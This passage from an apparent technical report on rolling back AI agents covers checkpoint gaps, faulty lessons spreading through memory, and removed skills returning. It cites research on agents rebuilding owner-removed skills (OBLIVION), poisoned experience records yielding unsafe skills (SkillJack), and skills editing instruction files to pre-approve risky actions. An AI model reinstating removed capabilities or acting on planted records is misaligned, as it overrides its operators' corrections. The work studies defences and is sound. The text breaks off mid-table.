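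Guaranteeing that each skill works separately does not guarantee that they work together. Two skills may use the same helper program, and editing one skill can change what the other receives from the helper. In 180 trials, the researchers edited two such skills in the same round and tested each one separately. Both still worked in 71.2% of the trials. Also testing the two together raised this to 81.6%. The joint test caught 71% of the faults between skills that the separate tests had missed, but only 52% in groups of five.

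### Claude Code's rewind

Claude Code's rewind command returns a session to an earlier point. According to Claude Code Docs' *Checkpointing*, the tool saves the state of the code before each prompt that starts a turn. It doesn't require any test to pass first, so these snapshots are not known to be good.

The user picks an earlier prompt and can restore the code, the conversation, or both. Restoring the code undoes only some changes.

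| Change made after the checkpoint | Does restoring the code undo it? |
|---|---|
| Claude edited a file with its file-editing tools | Yes |
| A shell command changed a file that Claude had already edited with those tools | Yes |
| A shell command changed any other file | No |
| A subagent, a helper agent working on part of the task, edited files that Claude had not | Usually no |
| A person or another session changed a file | Normally no |

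Claude Code does not track edits made by subagents, except when a skill runs as a subagent in the foreground. The documentation recommends version control such as Git for changes that rewind misses.

These gaps affect skills too. Rewinding the code should remove a new skill file that Claude wrote with its editing tools. But if Claude ran a script that generated the file, the file stays, and later sessions can load it.

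Checkpoints also expire. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them all about 30 days after the session last saved one, unless the user sets a longer period. Once a snapshot is deleted, a restore can fail with the message "No files were restored". The invoice agent handled 120 invoices in its faulty week. If each had been a prompt in one long session, the 100-checkpoint limit would have removed the snapshot from before the agent's 30-day rule by the time the accountant noticed.

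If the user rewinds the conversation and exits before sending another prompt, the removed messages can come back when the session resumes.

### What a snapshot leaves out

Some platforms save an agent's settings but rely on the other parts it uses still being there. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, lets customers return a hosted agent to an earlier version, but only while that version's knowledge bases, guardrails, and routes to other agents and functions remain available, according to its *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents*. A customer who has deleted a knowledge base cannot restore a version that used it. If the knowledge base still exists but its documents have changed, the rollback would presumably work, and the old instructions would then run on new data.

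The same can happen to a skill, which by Zhou and colleagues' definition includes its supporting resources. Restoring only SKILL.md may leave the old instructions calling a newer script. Lonkar lists what a complete recovery package for a whole agent may need: the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and interfaces, routing settings, information about the format of stored memories, and any steps needed to convert data back.

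In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) measured how much it can matter when part of the saved state is missing. They built a coding task in which some of the agent's progress was in a database outside the code repository, saved the state partway through, and had new agents continue from it. Four of five attempts succeeded with a snapshot of the whole machine, but none succeeded with only the saved code changes.

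On five ordinary coding tasks, starting afresh worked better than returning to saved states, with 17 successes in 25 runs compared with 6. Some saved states contained a plausible but wrong solution, and the new agent kept building on it. Graviet and Shah conclude that snapshots make it possible to restore a state but don't solve the problem of choosing which one to restore.

### Mixed versions

Restoring one layer of an agent without the others can create a combination that nobody has tested. Suppose a company saves its agent's skills, memory and tool settings together every Sunday and tests the whole agent each time. After four weeks it has four tested combinations. If it can restore each layer separately, there are $4^3 = 64$ possible combinations, 60 of which it has never tested.

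Restoring a snapshot can easily leave the files and conversation mismatched. If a Claude Code user restores only the code, the conversation still describes edits that are no longer in the files. *Planarian* (2026) identifies this as a general problem for systems that restore an agent's environment.

Restoring a file may have no effect on what an agent does if the agent has already read the faulty version. In one test in *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), an agent used a file of faulty predictions to decide how to allocate laboratory tests, and the faulty values changed 39 decisions. Replacing the file after the agent had read it corrected none of them, but restoring the agent's history, its tools' stored values and the files it had derived to their state before the agent read the faulty file corrected all 39.

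Warning an agent that a file has changed helps if the agent reads the file again. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tested agents whose files changed after they had read them. Without a warning, agents got 15 of 40 tasks right, even though the test software had often restored the files. With a warning, they got 23 right. Agents that reread the file after the warning were right in 17 of 18 cases. A system that either corrected the outdated text in the agent's context, or removed it and made the agent reread the file, got all 40 right.

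Restoring an agent's local files doesn't undo changes it made to remote services. In an example from *Planarian*, an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of the corrections. If the operator restores only the local files, the report disappears but the corrections stay. *Planarian*'s system saves the affected remote data along with the local files and running programs. This can work for a database, but it can't recall a sent email, and a restored agent may send the email again.

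### Restoring everything or reverting one item

Restoring the whole stored state avoids most of these mismatches and also removes faulty lessons that nobody has found. If the company restores all of the invoice agent's skills and memories from before the 30-day rule, the lesson "Supplier X double-bills" disappears without anyone having to look for it.

Restoring a week-old snapshot also deletes everything else the agent learned that week. Suppose it stored 40 memories, of which 3 came from a faulty rule in a skill file and 37 were sound, including a supplier's new bank details. A full restore deletes all 40, while reverting only the skill file keeps them all, including the 3 bad ones.

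*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of undoing a change to simulated agent settings. In each of 300 tasks, the goal was to undo one change while keeping a later, legitimate one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time, necessarily, because the snapshot predated both changes. Restoring only the parts that the first change had touched worked in all 300 tasks when the second change was elsewhere, but in only 159 when both changes affected the same part. It can fail there because, for example, if each change adds a filter to the same list, putting the old list back removes both filters.

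Sah and colleagues also had a model write a custom undo procedure for each change. These procedures did worse than the simple partial snapshot, with 243 and 131 successes. All of these results measure whether the settings ended up right. They don't show whether the second change still made sense without the first.

How much a full restore loses depends on how good the later learning was. *SKILL.nb* (2026) ran several systems through five rounds of web tasks, with each system carrying its stored procedures or memories forward. The one that checked updates before keeping them improved slightly, from 53.7% to 55.7%. The others got worse by 4.6 to 7.0 percentage points. If an agent stores its conclusions without checking them, restoring a month-old snapshot may lose little of value.

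The operator should save the current state before restoring an old one. Su and colleagues' system deletes all later versions when it rolls back, so sound memories from after the restored point are permanently lost unless someone has copied them. In Anthropic's memory stores, writing old content back adds another version instead of deleting the later ones. With a saved copy, the company can restore the invoice agent's whole state and then return the 37 sound memories, checking each one first. A record of which memories came from which skill would make this much faster.

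## Lessons and memories derived from the reverted item

Reverting a single skill file leaves both sound and bad lessons in memory, and the bad ones can still influence new tasks and new skills.

### How a lesson forms

*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (Xu and Wang, 2026) introduces MemCryst, a system that derives skills from memories and new memories from skills while the model's weights stay fixed. MemCryst stores experience in three forms. An episode covers one task, with evidence of what happened, a diagnosis of the outcome and a lesson. A fact is a short claim about a person or thing, with a note of the events it came from. A skill is a procedure with conditions for its use and links to the episodes that support it.

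If the invoice agent ran on a system like this, its faulty 30-day rule could spread as follows:

1. The skill shapes an episode. An invoice arrives from Supplier X for the same amount as an earlier one, and the agent follows the rule and rejects it.
2. The agent records the episode, noting that Supplier X sent a duplicate and that the check caught it.
3. The agent extracts a fact from the episode: "Supplier X double-bills."
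4. The fact gains support. When the agent rejects another invoice from the same firm, the system finds a matching fact and raises its count instead of storing it twice.
5. The episodes produce a new skill. At set intervals, the system groups similar episodes and has the model write a procedure from them, perhaps "Hold invoices from suppliers that double-bill until someone confirms delivery."

MemCryst audits each new procedure before adding it by comparing it with the episodes it was derived from. If those episodes already describe legitimate invoices as duplicates, the procedure fits them and should pass.

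When the accountant reverts the invoice skill on day 8, only the start of this chain changes. The next invoice from Supplier X passes the old check, but the agent also reads the fact and the new skill, so it holds the payment. It then records the hold as another episode, which can add support for the same conclusion even though the rule behind it is gone.

The counts can make a mistake look well established. In Xu and Wang's tests on simulated household tasks, the harness gave the model facts with their counts, such as that a desk lamp "can be used to examine objects (20x)", under a heading that described them as reliable. For the invoice agent, five rejections under one faulty rule would look like five separate confirmations.

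An agent's memory can also store the agent's own output as a fact about the world. In a test on conversations, one stored fact was that a character named Diana had answered a question about a high school with "Lincoln High". This fact had a count of 31 and was apparently the agent's own earlier answer to a quiz question.

MemCryst also scores each fact by how tasks turned out when the fact was in the model's context:

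$$C_f = \frac{h_f + 1}{n_f + 2}$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of those tasks and $h_f$ is the number that succeeded. A new fact starts at 1/2, and facts with higher scores rank higher in later searches. If the company counts a rejection as a success unless someone complains, the fact "Supplier X double-bills" would score 5/6 after being in context for four uncontested rejections. Xu and Wang warn that the score is not the probability that a claim is true, and they did not test how the system handles wrong feedback.

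Skills have a similar score, which carries over when the system revises a skill. If an operator restored a skill's old text under the same identity, the skill would presumably keep the score that the faulty version had earned.

Over 600 household tasks, the system accepted 154 revisions to five skills, or about 31 each, and later versions could draw on episodes that earlier versions had shaped. The links from skills to episodes help an operator trace a skill back to its evidence. But the fields that Xu and Wang list for an episode do not include the skills in use at the time, so an operator could not find every episode that a faulty skill had shaped from those fields alone. Xu and Wang did not test rollback, and the path from the 30-day rule to a new skill is an illustration of their mechanism.

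### Edits to other instruction files

A skill can also leave changes behind even if the agent draws no lesson from it. Many agents read standing instructions from files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that a skill with write access to the filesystem can change these files, and the new instructions then apply even in sessions that never load the skill. Edits to configuration files can go further, for example by approving risky operations in advance. These effects usually persist after the skill is removed.

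Li and colleagues focus on malicious skills, but a skill written in good faith can do the same thing. The invoice skill might have included an instruction to add "Treat repeated amounts as duplicates" to AGENTS.md. The accountant's revert would leave that line in place, and every agent that read the file would follow it.

An operator can find such edits by comparing the instruction and configuration files with copies made before the skill was in use. These files should change rarely, so the list of differences should be short. Asking the agent what it changed is less reliable. If the skill ran a script, only the script's output entered the model's context, so the agent may never have seen the edit. When it later reads the file, it cannot tell a line a user wrote from one a skill inserted.

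The same comparison works less well on a memory store, which is supposed to change every day. It would list "Supplier X double-bills" alongside everything else the agent had learned that week.

### What remains after someone deletes the source

The tests described earlier compared an agent with its twin within a single session. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for stored memories. For each invented secret, such as a private code, the researchers prepared two agents. One received the secret in a message. The harness then compiled that agent's records into a summary and deleted the original message. The other agent went through the same steps with a neutral message instead. The researchers then asked each agent directly for the secret.

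Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, gave the exact secret in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 built from unfamiliar templates. Agents that had never received the secret did not give it in any case.

The setup partly guaranteed this result. The summary was the text of the records joined together, and the harness put all the remaining memory into the model's context. When the agent had no summaries, deleting the message left nothing to recover. The test shows that deleting a source does not delete its copies, but it doesn't measure how often a real agent makes such copies.

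In a quarter of the cases behind that average, separate records held parts of the secret, and the model never put them together. In the rest, it recovered the secret 91% of the time in the first set and 85% in the second.

A follow-up experiment tested whether clearer instructions would help models combine the parts. The harness stored each secret's region, word and number in separate, labelled records. The models also had the rule for joining them. The complete secret appeared nowhere in memory, yet three small models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When the number was missing, no model could reconstruct the whole secret, but the models still revealed the region and the word in at least 69 of 104 cases. An operator who searches a store for the full text of a deleted item would miss these remaining parts.

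Removing or rebuilding every summary made from the deleted message brought recovery to zero. The harness could do this because it had a complete record of which summary came from which message. Saleh and colleagues describe this as an idealised upper limit, since a real system may not have recorded every dependency.

A filter that stopped the agent from saving the exact secret again left the summary alone, so the agent could still reveal what was in it. Of 76 Qwen agents that had revealed the secret, 64 revealed it again in a fresh session when they had saved nothing, and all 76 did when they had saved it. Saving the secret again had no consistent effect on the other two models. Still, questioning an agent about leftover information may create a new memory, so it is safer to question a copy or block the agent from writing to memory.

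Scoring errors can also hide failures. With one answer format, the scoring program checked the wrong field and recorded zero recoveries for Mistral and Phi-3, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively.

Skills can remain in the same way after their sources are deleted. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, planted records of unsafe behaviour in an agent's past experience and let the system extract skills from them. Across 25 test tasks, the agent 40% of the time selected a skill that automated checks judged unsafe. After the researchers deleted the source records, the rate was 32%, or 80% of the original rate.

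That 80% is eight tasks out of ten, too few for a precise estimate. Deleting the records did not change the skill library, so the small drop may just be variation between runs. Ying and colleagues used one model and judged the skills it selected, without carrying out the resulting actions.

In a larger set of cases, a language model acting as a judge flagged 98.5% of the planted records as unsafe, but only 11.4% of the skills that one system extracted from them. So someone who knows what the bad record looked like may not recognise the skill that came from it.

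### Searching for leftovers

Without a complete record of dependencies, an operator has to search for related items. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for 456 invented secrets in conversations averaging 2,893 messages. For each secret, some messages stated it outright, and about eight others implied it when read together.

The researchers deleted the messages that stated the secret, along with everything the memory system had derived from them. They then had the system search for 20 related messages, and a language model chose ten of these to delete as well. Finally, they gave the remaining evidence to a model and asked it a multiple-choice question about the secret, which it could decline to answer. The model still answered correctly in 39% to 76% of cases across five memory designs and four models.

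The condition for success is strict. Let $D$ be the messages that state the secret and $X$ the messages deleted. A sufficient set $S$ is a group of other messages that together imply the secret, with none to spare. The deletion succeeds if

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \text{ for every } S.$$

The operator must delete every direct statement and at least one message from each sufficient set. A typical secret had about 16 such sets, but they overlapped, so three well-chosen deletions were enough on average. The ten extra deletions would have been more than enough if the search had found the right messages.

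The results depended heavily on how the messages implied the secret. The table gives averages over the four models for the design that stores each message unchanged and retrieves messages one at a time.

| How the messages imply the secret | Example | Recovered after deleting direct statements | Recovered after ten more deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of relationships | A contract names a firm, a filing names its owner, and a dinner record names the owner's spouse | 99.1% | 70.4% |
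| Several details about one thing | A code name, a site visit and an address identify a company being bought | 100% | 47.6% |
| The order of events | An offer, a revision and a withdrawal establish what now holds | 99.8% | 44.7% |
| A combination of values | Several payments add up to a debt | 92.3% | 12.5% |

Chains of messages survived deletion best because they share few words with the request to delete. In one case, a user asked the agent to forget that the company had hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. The chain had four links, each supported by two messages, and deleting both messages for any one link would have broken the chain. The search found only two of the eight messages, and they supported different links. After the system deleted them, every link still had at least one message, so the secret could still be recovered.

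Widening the search for candidates reduced recovery more than deleting more of them. On a subset of the secrets, increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 60 while still deleting ten lowered recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points. Deleting all 20 of the original candidates lowered it by at most 6.5 points.

An agent may also appear to have forgotten information that is still stored, because its search misses it. After the cleanup, the design in the table answered 8% to 11% of questions through its own search, and 41% to 46% when the model received all the surviving evidence.

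Most of this surviving evidence consisted of ordinary messages, many of them sent before anyone stated the secret. The agent's twin would have them too, so they are not residue in the sense used here. The results are better evidence of how hard it is to search than of how far a faulty item spreads. Searching is also hard in rollback, because related items may have no words in common, as with "Supplier X double-bills" and "reject matching amounts within 30 days".

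Asking the agent to forget also works badly. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on long conversations containing 135 requests to forget something. They compared each conversation with a version without the requests, so a system got no credit for forgetting something it had never stored. A system passed a request only if it forgot the item, resisted five kinds of attempts to extract it, kept unrelated facts and could still learn similar ones. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

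This pass mark is demanding, but the systems also answered correctly only 7% to 41% of the basic questions about whether they had forgotten the item. Many could not delete anything during a conversation, and one stored the request to forget as another message. LangMem could delete, but it sometimes removed too much, including a street address that nobody had asked it to forget.

Correcting an item worked better than removing it. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time after a user replaced an old one. But the old value remained in storage, and the systems often revealed it when the researchers pressed them. If the accountant tells the invoice agent that Supplier X bills honestly, the agent may accept the correction and still retrieve the earlier accusation later.

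### When erasing a memory works

Tests with planted secrets measure whether an agent can repeat something. A lesson can also survive as a habit, as in the earlier test where agents kept avoiding a provider after the user withdrew the preference. Conversely, an agent might remember that it once suspected Supplier X but treat the firm normally. Testing whether a lesson still affects an agent therefore requires observing what the agent does.

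In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) erased memories from a coding agent in a simulated world, and this worked well. Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours, with no assigned goal, on an island with hills, blocks, a rock and a ring. They kept a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques, both in plain text, which carried over when the conversation and the island reset each hour. The researchers then gave the agents four goals, with an hour for each.

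One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island started with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but most agents had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced more blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's two memory files and ran it five times on each goal. Its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. Of 13 agents with no experience of the island, 11 did no better, building two towers or fewer.

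Another agent's files falsely stated that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that the agent should throw them instead. After the researchers removed every mention of this belief, the agent built taller towers. The company needs to do something similar with "Supplier X double-bills".

The erasures worked because the model's weights were fixed, so everything the agents had learned on the island was in files that the researchers could read and edit. The researchers removed every mention of the chosen item, and the agent then began a new session without the old conversation. Saleh and colleagues' test fits this explanation, since recovery there also stopped once every tracked copy was gone.

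Finding every mention is easier for a distinctive technique, such as throwing a rock to make blocks, than for a rule whose consequences never refer to it. If the accountant erased every mention of the 30-day rule, the conclusion "Supplier X double-bills" would remain. To get the same result, the accountant would also have to find the conclusions that depended on the rule.

The experiment was also small. The researchers chose three agents and erased one item from each, and five runs per goal could easily be too few to detect a modest change in the other scores. The third erasure did have a side effect. After losing a technique for throwing blocks while jumping, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the island's highest point. But it did better at getting as many objects as possible up there, probably because it went back to carrying them and placing them by hand.

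## How a removed skill can return

A month after the accountant reverts the invoice skill, the agent may start rejecting weekly orders again. The rule may never have been fully removed. If the skill had added "Treat repeated amounts as duplicates" to AGENTS.md, the agent would have kept following that line after the revert. The agent may also have rebuilt the rule after it was removed.

Timing helps to tell whether part of the rule survived the revert or the agent rebuilt it. If the agent rejects the first weekly order after the revert, something survived. If it accepts several and then starts rejecting them, the operator should look for a skill or memory written since the revert. More cleaning will remove a surviving line, but an agent that has rebuilt a rule once can do so again, so the operator also has to control what the agent saves.

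A skill can come back by three routes:

- Leftovers. Old transcripts, helper files, tool descriptions and memories may hold enough of the skill for the agent to reassemble it.
- Relearning. The agent meets the same problem under the same incentives and draws the same lesson.
- Weights. If someone trained the model on the skill, deleting the file does not change what the model learned.

An agent may also reinstall a copy that someone else kept, but preventing that means tracing the copies.

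### Rebuilding from leftovers

*OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could restore a skill after its owner had removed it from the registry, the list of skills and tools the agent may use. The paper compares the problem to uninstalling a phone app, which can leave behind files and databases that other apps later exploit. In the tests, material about the removed skill remained in places such as archives, transcripts, memory entries and draft registry entries. The agent had ordinary tools for reading files, searching memory, and writing files and registry entries.

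A rebuild counted only if it produced an effect the test software could observe, such as a saved helper program, a newly registered tool or a record of the skill being called. Reading an old transcript or explaining the removed skill did not count.

The benchmark had 88 attempts to rebuild a removed skill and 72 legitimate tasks. With no defence, all 88 attempts succeeded. Each attempt came with leftovers and a way to rebuild a working skill from them, so the result shows that rebuilding was possible but not how often an agent would do it in ordinary work.

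Coordinated erasure, one of the defence's two parts, removes what is left of a skill from the registry, memory, files, transcripts and tool descriptions in a single operation. The software first prepares the deletions in every location, and cancels them all if any preparation fails. This reduces the risk of cleaning one store while another keeps a copy.

The other part of the defence is a check when the skill could be reinstated, because the erasure may miss something. The agent can still read and summarise old material, but the software labels anything derived from the removed skill and keeps the label on it through later steps. When labelled material is about to become a saved program, a registered tool or an outside action, the software can block or flag the step. With this defence, 10 of the 88 attempts succeeded. With an earlier version that had narrower rules, 66 succeeded.

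All 64 ordinary legitimate tasks still worked. Performance fell on a separate set of 128 legitimate tasks that resembled rebuilding, such as creating helper programs or updating tool descriptions. The agent passed 84.4% of these with no defence, 74.2% with OBLIVION (13 fewer tasks), and only 18.8% under the most aggressive erasure. Another defence, which checks whether each action serves the user's goal, stopped every rebuild, but the agent then failed all 64 ordinary tasks.

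The 11.4% probably overstates what the defence would prevent in a real deployment. OBLIVION blocked 13 of the 160 cases, the same number as the earlier rules, but it flagged 73 others without blocking them, up from 9. In the benchmark, a flag lets the action continue, and Shan and colleagues warn that flags are not enforcement. A company would have to decide which flags should stop the agent, and might then block more legitimate work.

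The test software also simulated the effects, logging registry changes, outside actions and code execution without carrying them out. The results therefore show whether an agent could put a removed skill back into a usable place, but not how much damage the restored skill would do.

### Learning the same lesson again

The agent may write the skill again even after every leftover is removed, because its original reason for writing it remains. The next time the invoice agent misses a duplicate with a new number, it will have the same evidence for the 30-day rule. If the company counts missed duplicates but not valid invoices wrongly rejected, the rule will also look like an improvement again.

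An identical agent that never had the rule might write it too, so deleting the rule may not keep it from returning. A company that wants it to stay gone has to change either what the agent knows about the failure or how the company scores the agent's work.

Models also tend to propose the same ideas repeatedly. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) had three open-weight models try to improve an agent that operates phone screens. In each round, a model chose one change from a catalogue of 40, and the software kept the change only if accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. Each change had a name, so the researchers could tell exactly when a model proposed one that had already failed.

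They then erased the history at 120 moments from these runs, so the model saw only the current setup and the catalogue. In 51% of these cases, it chose a change that had already failed there. Most of the failed changes had looked promising to the model in the first place, and they still did without the history.

Removing some text from a skill makes little difference because the model already knows the content. Guo and colleagues compared deletions of equal amounts of text from expert-written skills. Deleting items that the model never included when writing its own skills on the topic lowered pass rates by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points. Deleting items that it included at least once changed pass rates by between −1.1 and +2.3 points. So if a faulty skill consists mostly of advice the model would give anyway, removing the file may not change the agent's behaviour much.

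The agent can also look up the removed information again. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, treat tools as a separate channel alongside weights and memory, because an agent with web search can recover information that its owner removed from both. If the invoice agent had taken its rule from a public guide to spotting duplicate bills, it could find the guide again.

### Skills trained into the weights

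Agents normally keep what they learn in files, but some developers train skills into the model so it can use them without loading any text. A company might also fine-tune its model on records of past work, including a week when the agent followed a faulty rule.

A skill stored in a model's weights can seem lost when it is only hard to access. In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on one family of procedures and then on another. Given a request, the model had to produce a complete workflow with the right steps, details and connections. With each of three training methods, its success rate on the old family fell from around 80% to zero within ten training steps on the new one.

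A version of the model that had failed all 408 requests from the old family succeeded on 69.85% of them when it was told which procedure each request called for. The hint gave away part of the answer, so the researchers also gave it to the original model, which had never trained on these procedures. That model usually picked the right procedure but produced no completely correct workflow. The trained model must therefore have kept much of what it had learned.

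The remaining skill wore away as training continued. Within 20 steps, success with the hint had dropped to just under 60% for two training methods and to zero for the third. But the forgetting in this study was a side effect of learning something else, and a deliberate attempt to remove the skill might do better or worse. An operator who tests with only ordinary questions may conclude that a skill is gone when naming it would bring it back.

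Deleted content can also return by passing between the model's weights and the agent's memory. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow. After someone deletes a memory, the model may produce the same content from its weights, and the agent may save it as a new memory. Conversely, content removed from the weights may return if it remains in memory and enters the data for the next round of training. The paper's method deletes the material from memory before retraining the model, so that the retraining does not draw on it.

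The surest remedy is to restore weights saved before the training, but this also removes everything else the model has learned since. Storing skills separately could reduce that loss. To protect old skills from new training, Qiu and colleagues put each family of skills in its own small add-on, about 0.19% of the model's size. In principle, an operator could delete one add-on and leave the others alone, although the researchers did not test this. Each add-on held between 9 and 40 skills, so deleting one to remove a faulty skill would also remove many sound ones.

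### Whether to keep a record of the failure

If the company erases every trace of the 30-day rule, the agent has no warning against writing it again. A note of the rule and why it failed would provide that warning, but the agent could also use the note to rebuild the rule.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, observed both problems in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 tasks that required tool calls. Gumaan varied what remained of each failed call in the conversation.

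| Treatment of the failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one exactly | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it with the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep it and tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replace it with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Keep it and have software block exact repeats | 8% | 42% |
| Delete it | 80% | 33% |

Deletion led to the most repetition by far. It returned the model to exactly the situation that had produced the failed call, and because the model always chose the most probable next token, the model made the same call again. Adding some randomness to the choice of tokens should weaken this effect.

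Keeping the call caused trouble too. To measure this, Gumaan compared the probability of a failed call $a$ before and after the record of it entered the context:

$$G(a) = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the call, $C$ is the context before the attempt, and $C \oplus (a, o)$ is that context plus the call and its error message $o$. $G$ is positive if the record discourages repetition. It was negative for all six small models tested, so the record made them more likely to repeat the call. Most of this effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, and Gumaan attributes 83% of it to the presence of the call's text, which the models tended to copy.

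Describing the failure keeps the model from copying the bad call, but it still changes the context. The model still sometimes repeated the call, because it could work it out from the goal and the available tools. Less repetition did not consistently lead to more solved tasks, though with 24 tasks these differences are uncertain.

Larger models made better use of a record, provided it was explicit. In the catalogue experiment, the models chose failed changes 51% of the time with no history and 30% with the ordinary history of attempts and scores. Adding a sentence that listed the changes already in use or tried and rejected cut this to 9%. Adding "Do not propose any of them" lowered it to 3%, but this further drop was not statistically significant. The ordinary history had opposite effects on different models, making one of the three repeat itself more. In a separate comparison, a model trained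 to reason at length repeated a failed change in 2 of 40 cases, compared with 18 for its ordinary counterpart.

That sentence listed only the changes' codes, so it warned the models without adding any instructions they could reuse. Listing codes works when the options come from a fixed list, but an agent that writes its own skills can phrase the 30-day rule in many ways, and a code for the old version will not match a new one. The blocklist in *Agentic Unlearning* has a similar limit. It stores the identifiers of deleted memories and keeps those memories out of searches, but a newly written memory with the same content would have a new identifier.

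Systems that improve skills automatically often keep records as well as the skills themselves. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian et al., 2026) describes a system that proposes and tests one change to a skill at a time. If the score does not beat the previous best, the system restores the old skills. It never rolls back its wiki, a set of notes on what has worked and failed. A log in the wiki records the exact change in every proposal, its score and whether the system accepted it, so that the system can avoid repeating failures when it proposes new changes.

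The agent doing the tasks cannot read the wiki during training. This largely resolves the dilemma by keeping the record away from the agent that might act on it. It also led to better skills. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 63.7% when that agent couldn't read the wiki, 60.9% when it could, and 48.7% when there was no wiki. These figures measure the effect of the whole wiki, which also holds successful strategies, so they don't isolate the effect of the log of rejected changes.

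In a narrower test, *SkillOpt* (2026) removed the list of recently rejected edits that it keeps for the model that revises the skill, and accuracy fell by 1.6, 4.6 and 2.4 percentage points on three benchmarks. Such a list can be short and temporary. *MOSCOPT* (2026) keeps ten rejections per skill by default, summarises each edit in at most 200 characters, and clears the list at the start of each pass through the training tasks.

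Rejected changes may also be worth keeping for their good parts. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026) presents SkillPivot, in which a language model scores each proposed change on whether it preserves useful rules and whether its new advice applies beyond the cases that prompted it. If either score is below 0.5, the skill stays as it was and the system keeps the change only as a candidate record. Running without this reviewer gave slightly higher short-term accuracy on some groups of tasks, which suggests that the reviewer rejects some useful changes. *EVISKILL* (2026) found that selected edits from rejected revisions improved accuracy when applied together, but it measured this on the training tasks, so the gain may not carry over to new ones.

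Keeping a record makes sense for ordinary mistakes such as the 30-day rule. The rule's text is harmless in itself, the agent is likely to generate the rule again, and knowing why it failed may help someone write a better check. The company should store the record where only the people or software that revise skills can read it, and clearly mark the rule as tried and rejected.

Full erasure suits skills whose content is itself the problem, such as one containing a customer's personal data, a leaked password or instructions planted by an attacker. A log with the exact text of such a skill would be another copy to find and delete. The agent is also less likely to relearn this content, since checking more invoices won't lead it to the same password. It could still rediscover a dangerous procedure, so the company would need to check what the agent installs.

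For the invoice agent, a check that includes a supplier with identical weekly orders can serve much of the same purpose as a record. It would catch the 30-day rule however the agent worded it, without the agent having to read a description of the rule.

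## Outputs, decisions and actions that have left the agent

Keeping the 30-day rule from returning protects future invoices. It does nothing for the 14 that the agent has already rejected, or for the suppliers who received its emails. A short argument explains why a rollback leaves these effects in place:

1. A rollback changes only the state it covers.
2. An external effect is a change outside the agent's own stored state, so rolling back the agent does not cover it.
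3. The effect therefore remains unless someone takes a further action.

How much a rollback covers is partly a choice. *Planarian*'s system saves some remote data along with the agent's local files, and a company could save its accounts system the same way. But restoring last week's accounts would also erase every entry other people had made since. A rollback can also cover less than the operator expects. For example, Claude Code's rewind does not track some files.

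Restoring a snapshot cannot undo some of an agent's actions. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the examples of a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out. Similarly, the company cannot restore a supplier's inbox to last week's state, because it does not control that inbox.

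Effects that end on their own are an exception to this conclusion. A hotel's hold on a room, for example, lapses at a set time even if nobody cancels it. But waiting is risky as a general policy because other effects grow, and an unpaid invoice may start to accrue interest.

### Hard cases

An unsent draft can be an external effect even if nobody has read it, depending on where it is stored. Restoring the agent's working folder removes any drafts kept there. But a draft saved in the company's mail system is still there after the rollback, and a colleague may find it and send it.

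Some mail services hold a message for a few seconds after the user presses "send" so that the user can cancel it. Rolling back the agent during those seconds does not stop the message. Someone has to use the mail service's own cancel command in time. Once the message reaches the recipient's mailbox, the sender usually has no reliable way to remove it.

If the agent has merged code into a shared program but the company has not deployed it, the code does not affect customers yet. A programmer can revert the merge so that the next release leaves the code out. This rolls back the code repository, and someone has to do it separately from rolling back the agent. Reverting the merge becomes harder once colleagues have written new code that relies on it.

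Replacing an incorrect report does not undo its effect on people who have already read it. Suppose the agent's weekly report wrongly states that Supplier X submitted five duplicate invoices, and a purchasing manager reads it. Replacing the file corrects what later readers see, but the manager still believes the old version until someone tells them it was wrong.

The manager might then move the next order to another supplier. The agent did not place that order, so its log would not contain it. The manager may also have had other reasons, such as price, so nobody can be sure what they would have done without the report. The company can tell the manager that the accusation was false and let them choose again, but by then it may have signed a contract with the new supplier.

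### Withdrawable, compensable and permanent effects

During the clean-up, the company can withdraw an effect if it can remove the change before anyone has relied on it. If the effect has to stand, the company can compensate for it with a new action that offsets the first, such as a refund or a correction notice. An effect is permanent if nothing the company can do will restore what was lost.

Suppose one of the 14 rejected invoices was for $5,000, arrived on day 1 and offered 2% off for payment within five days. By the time the accountant reverts the skill on day 8, the company has lost the $100 discount.

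| Effect of the faulty rule | Type | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
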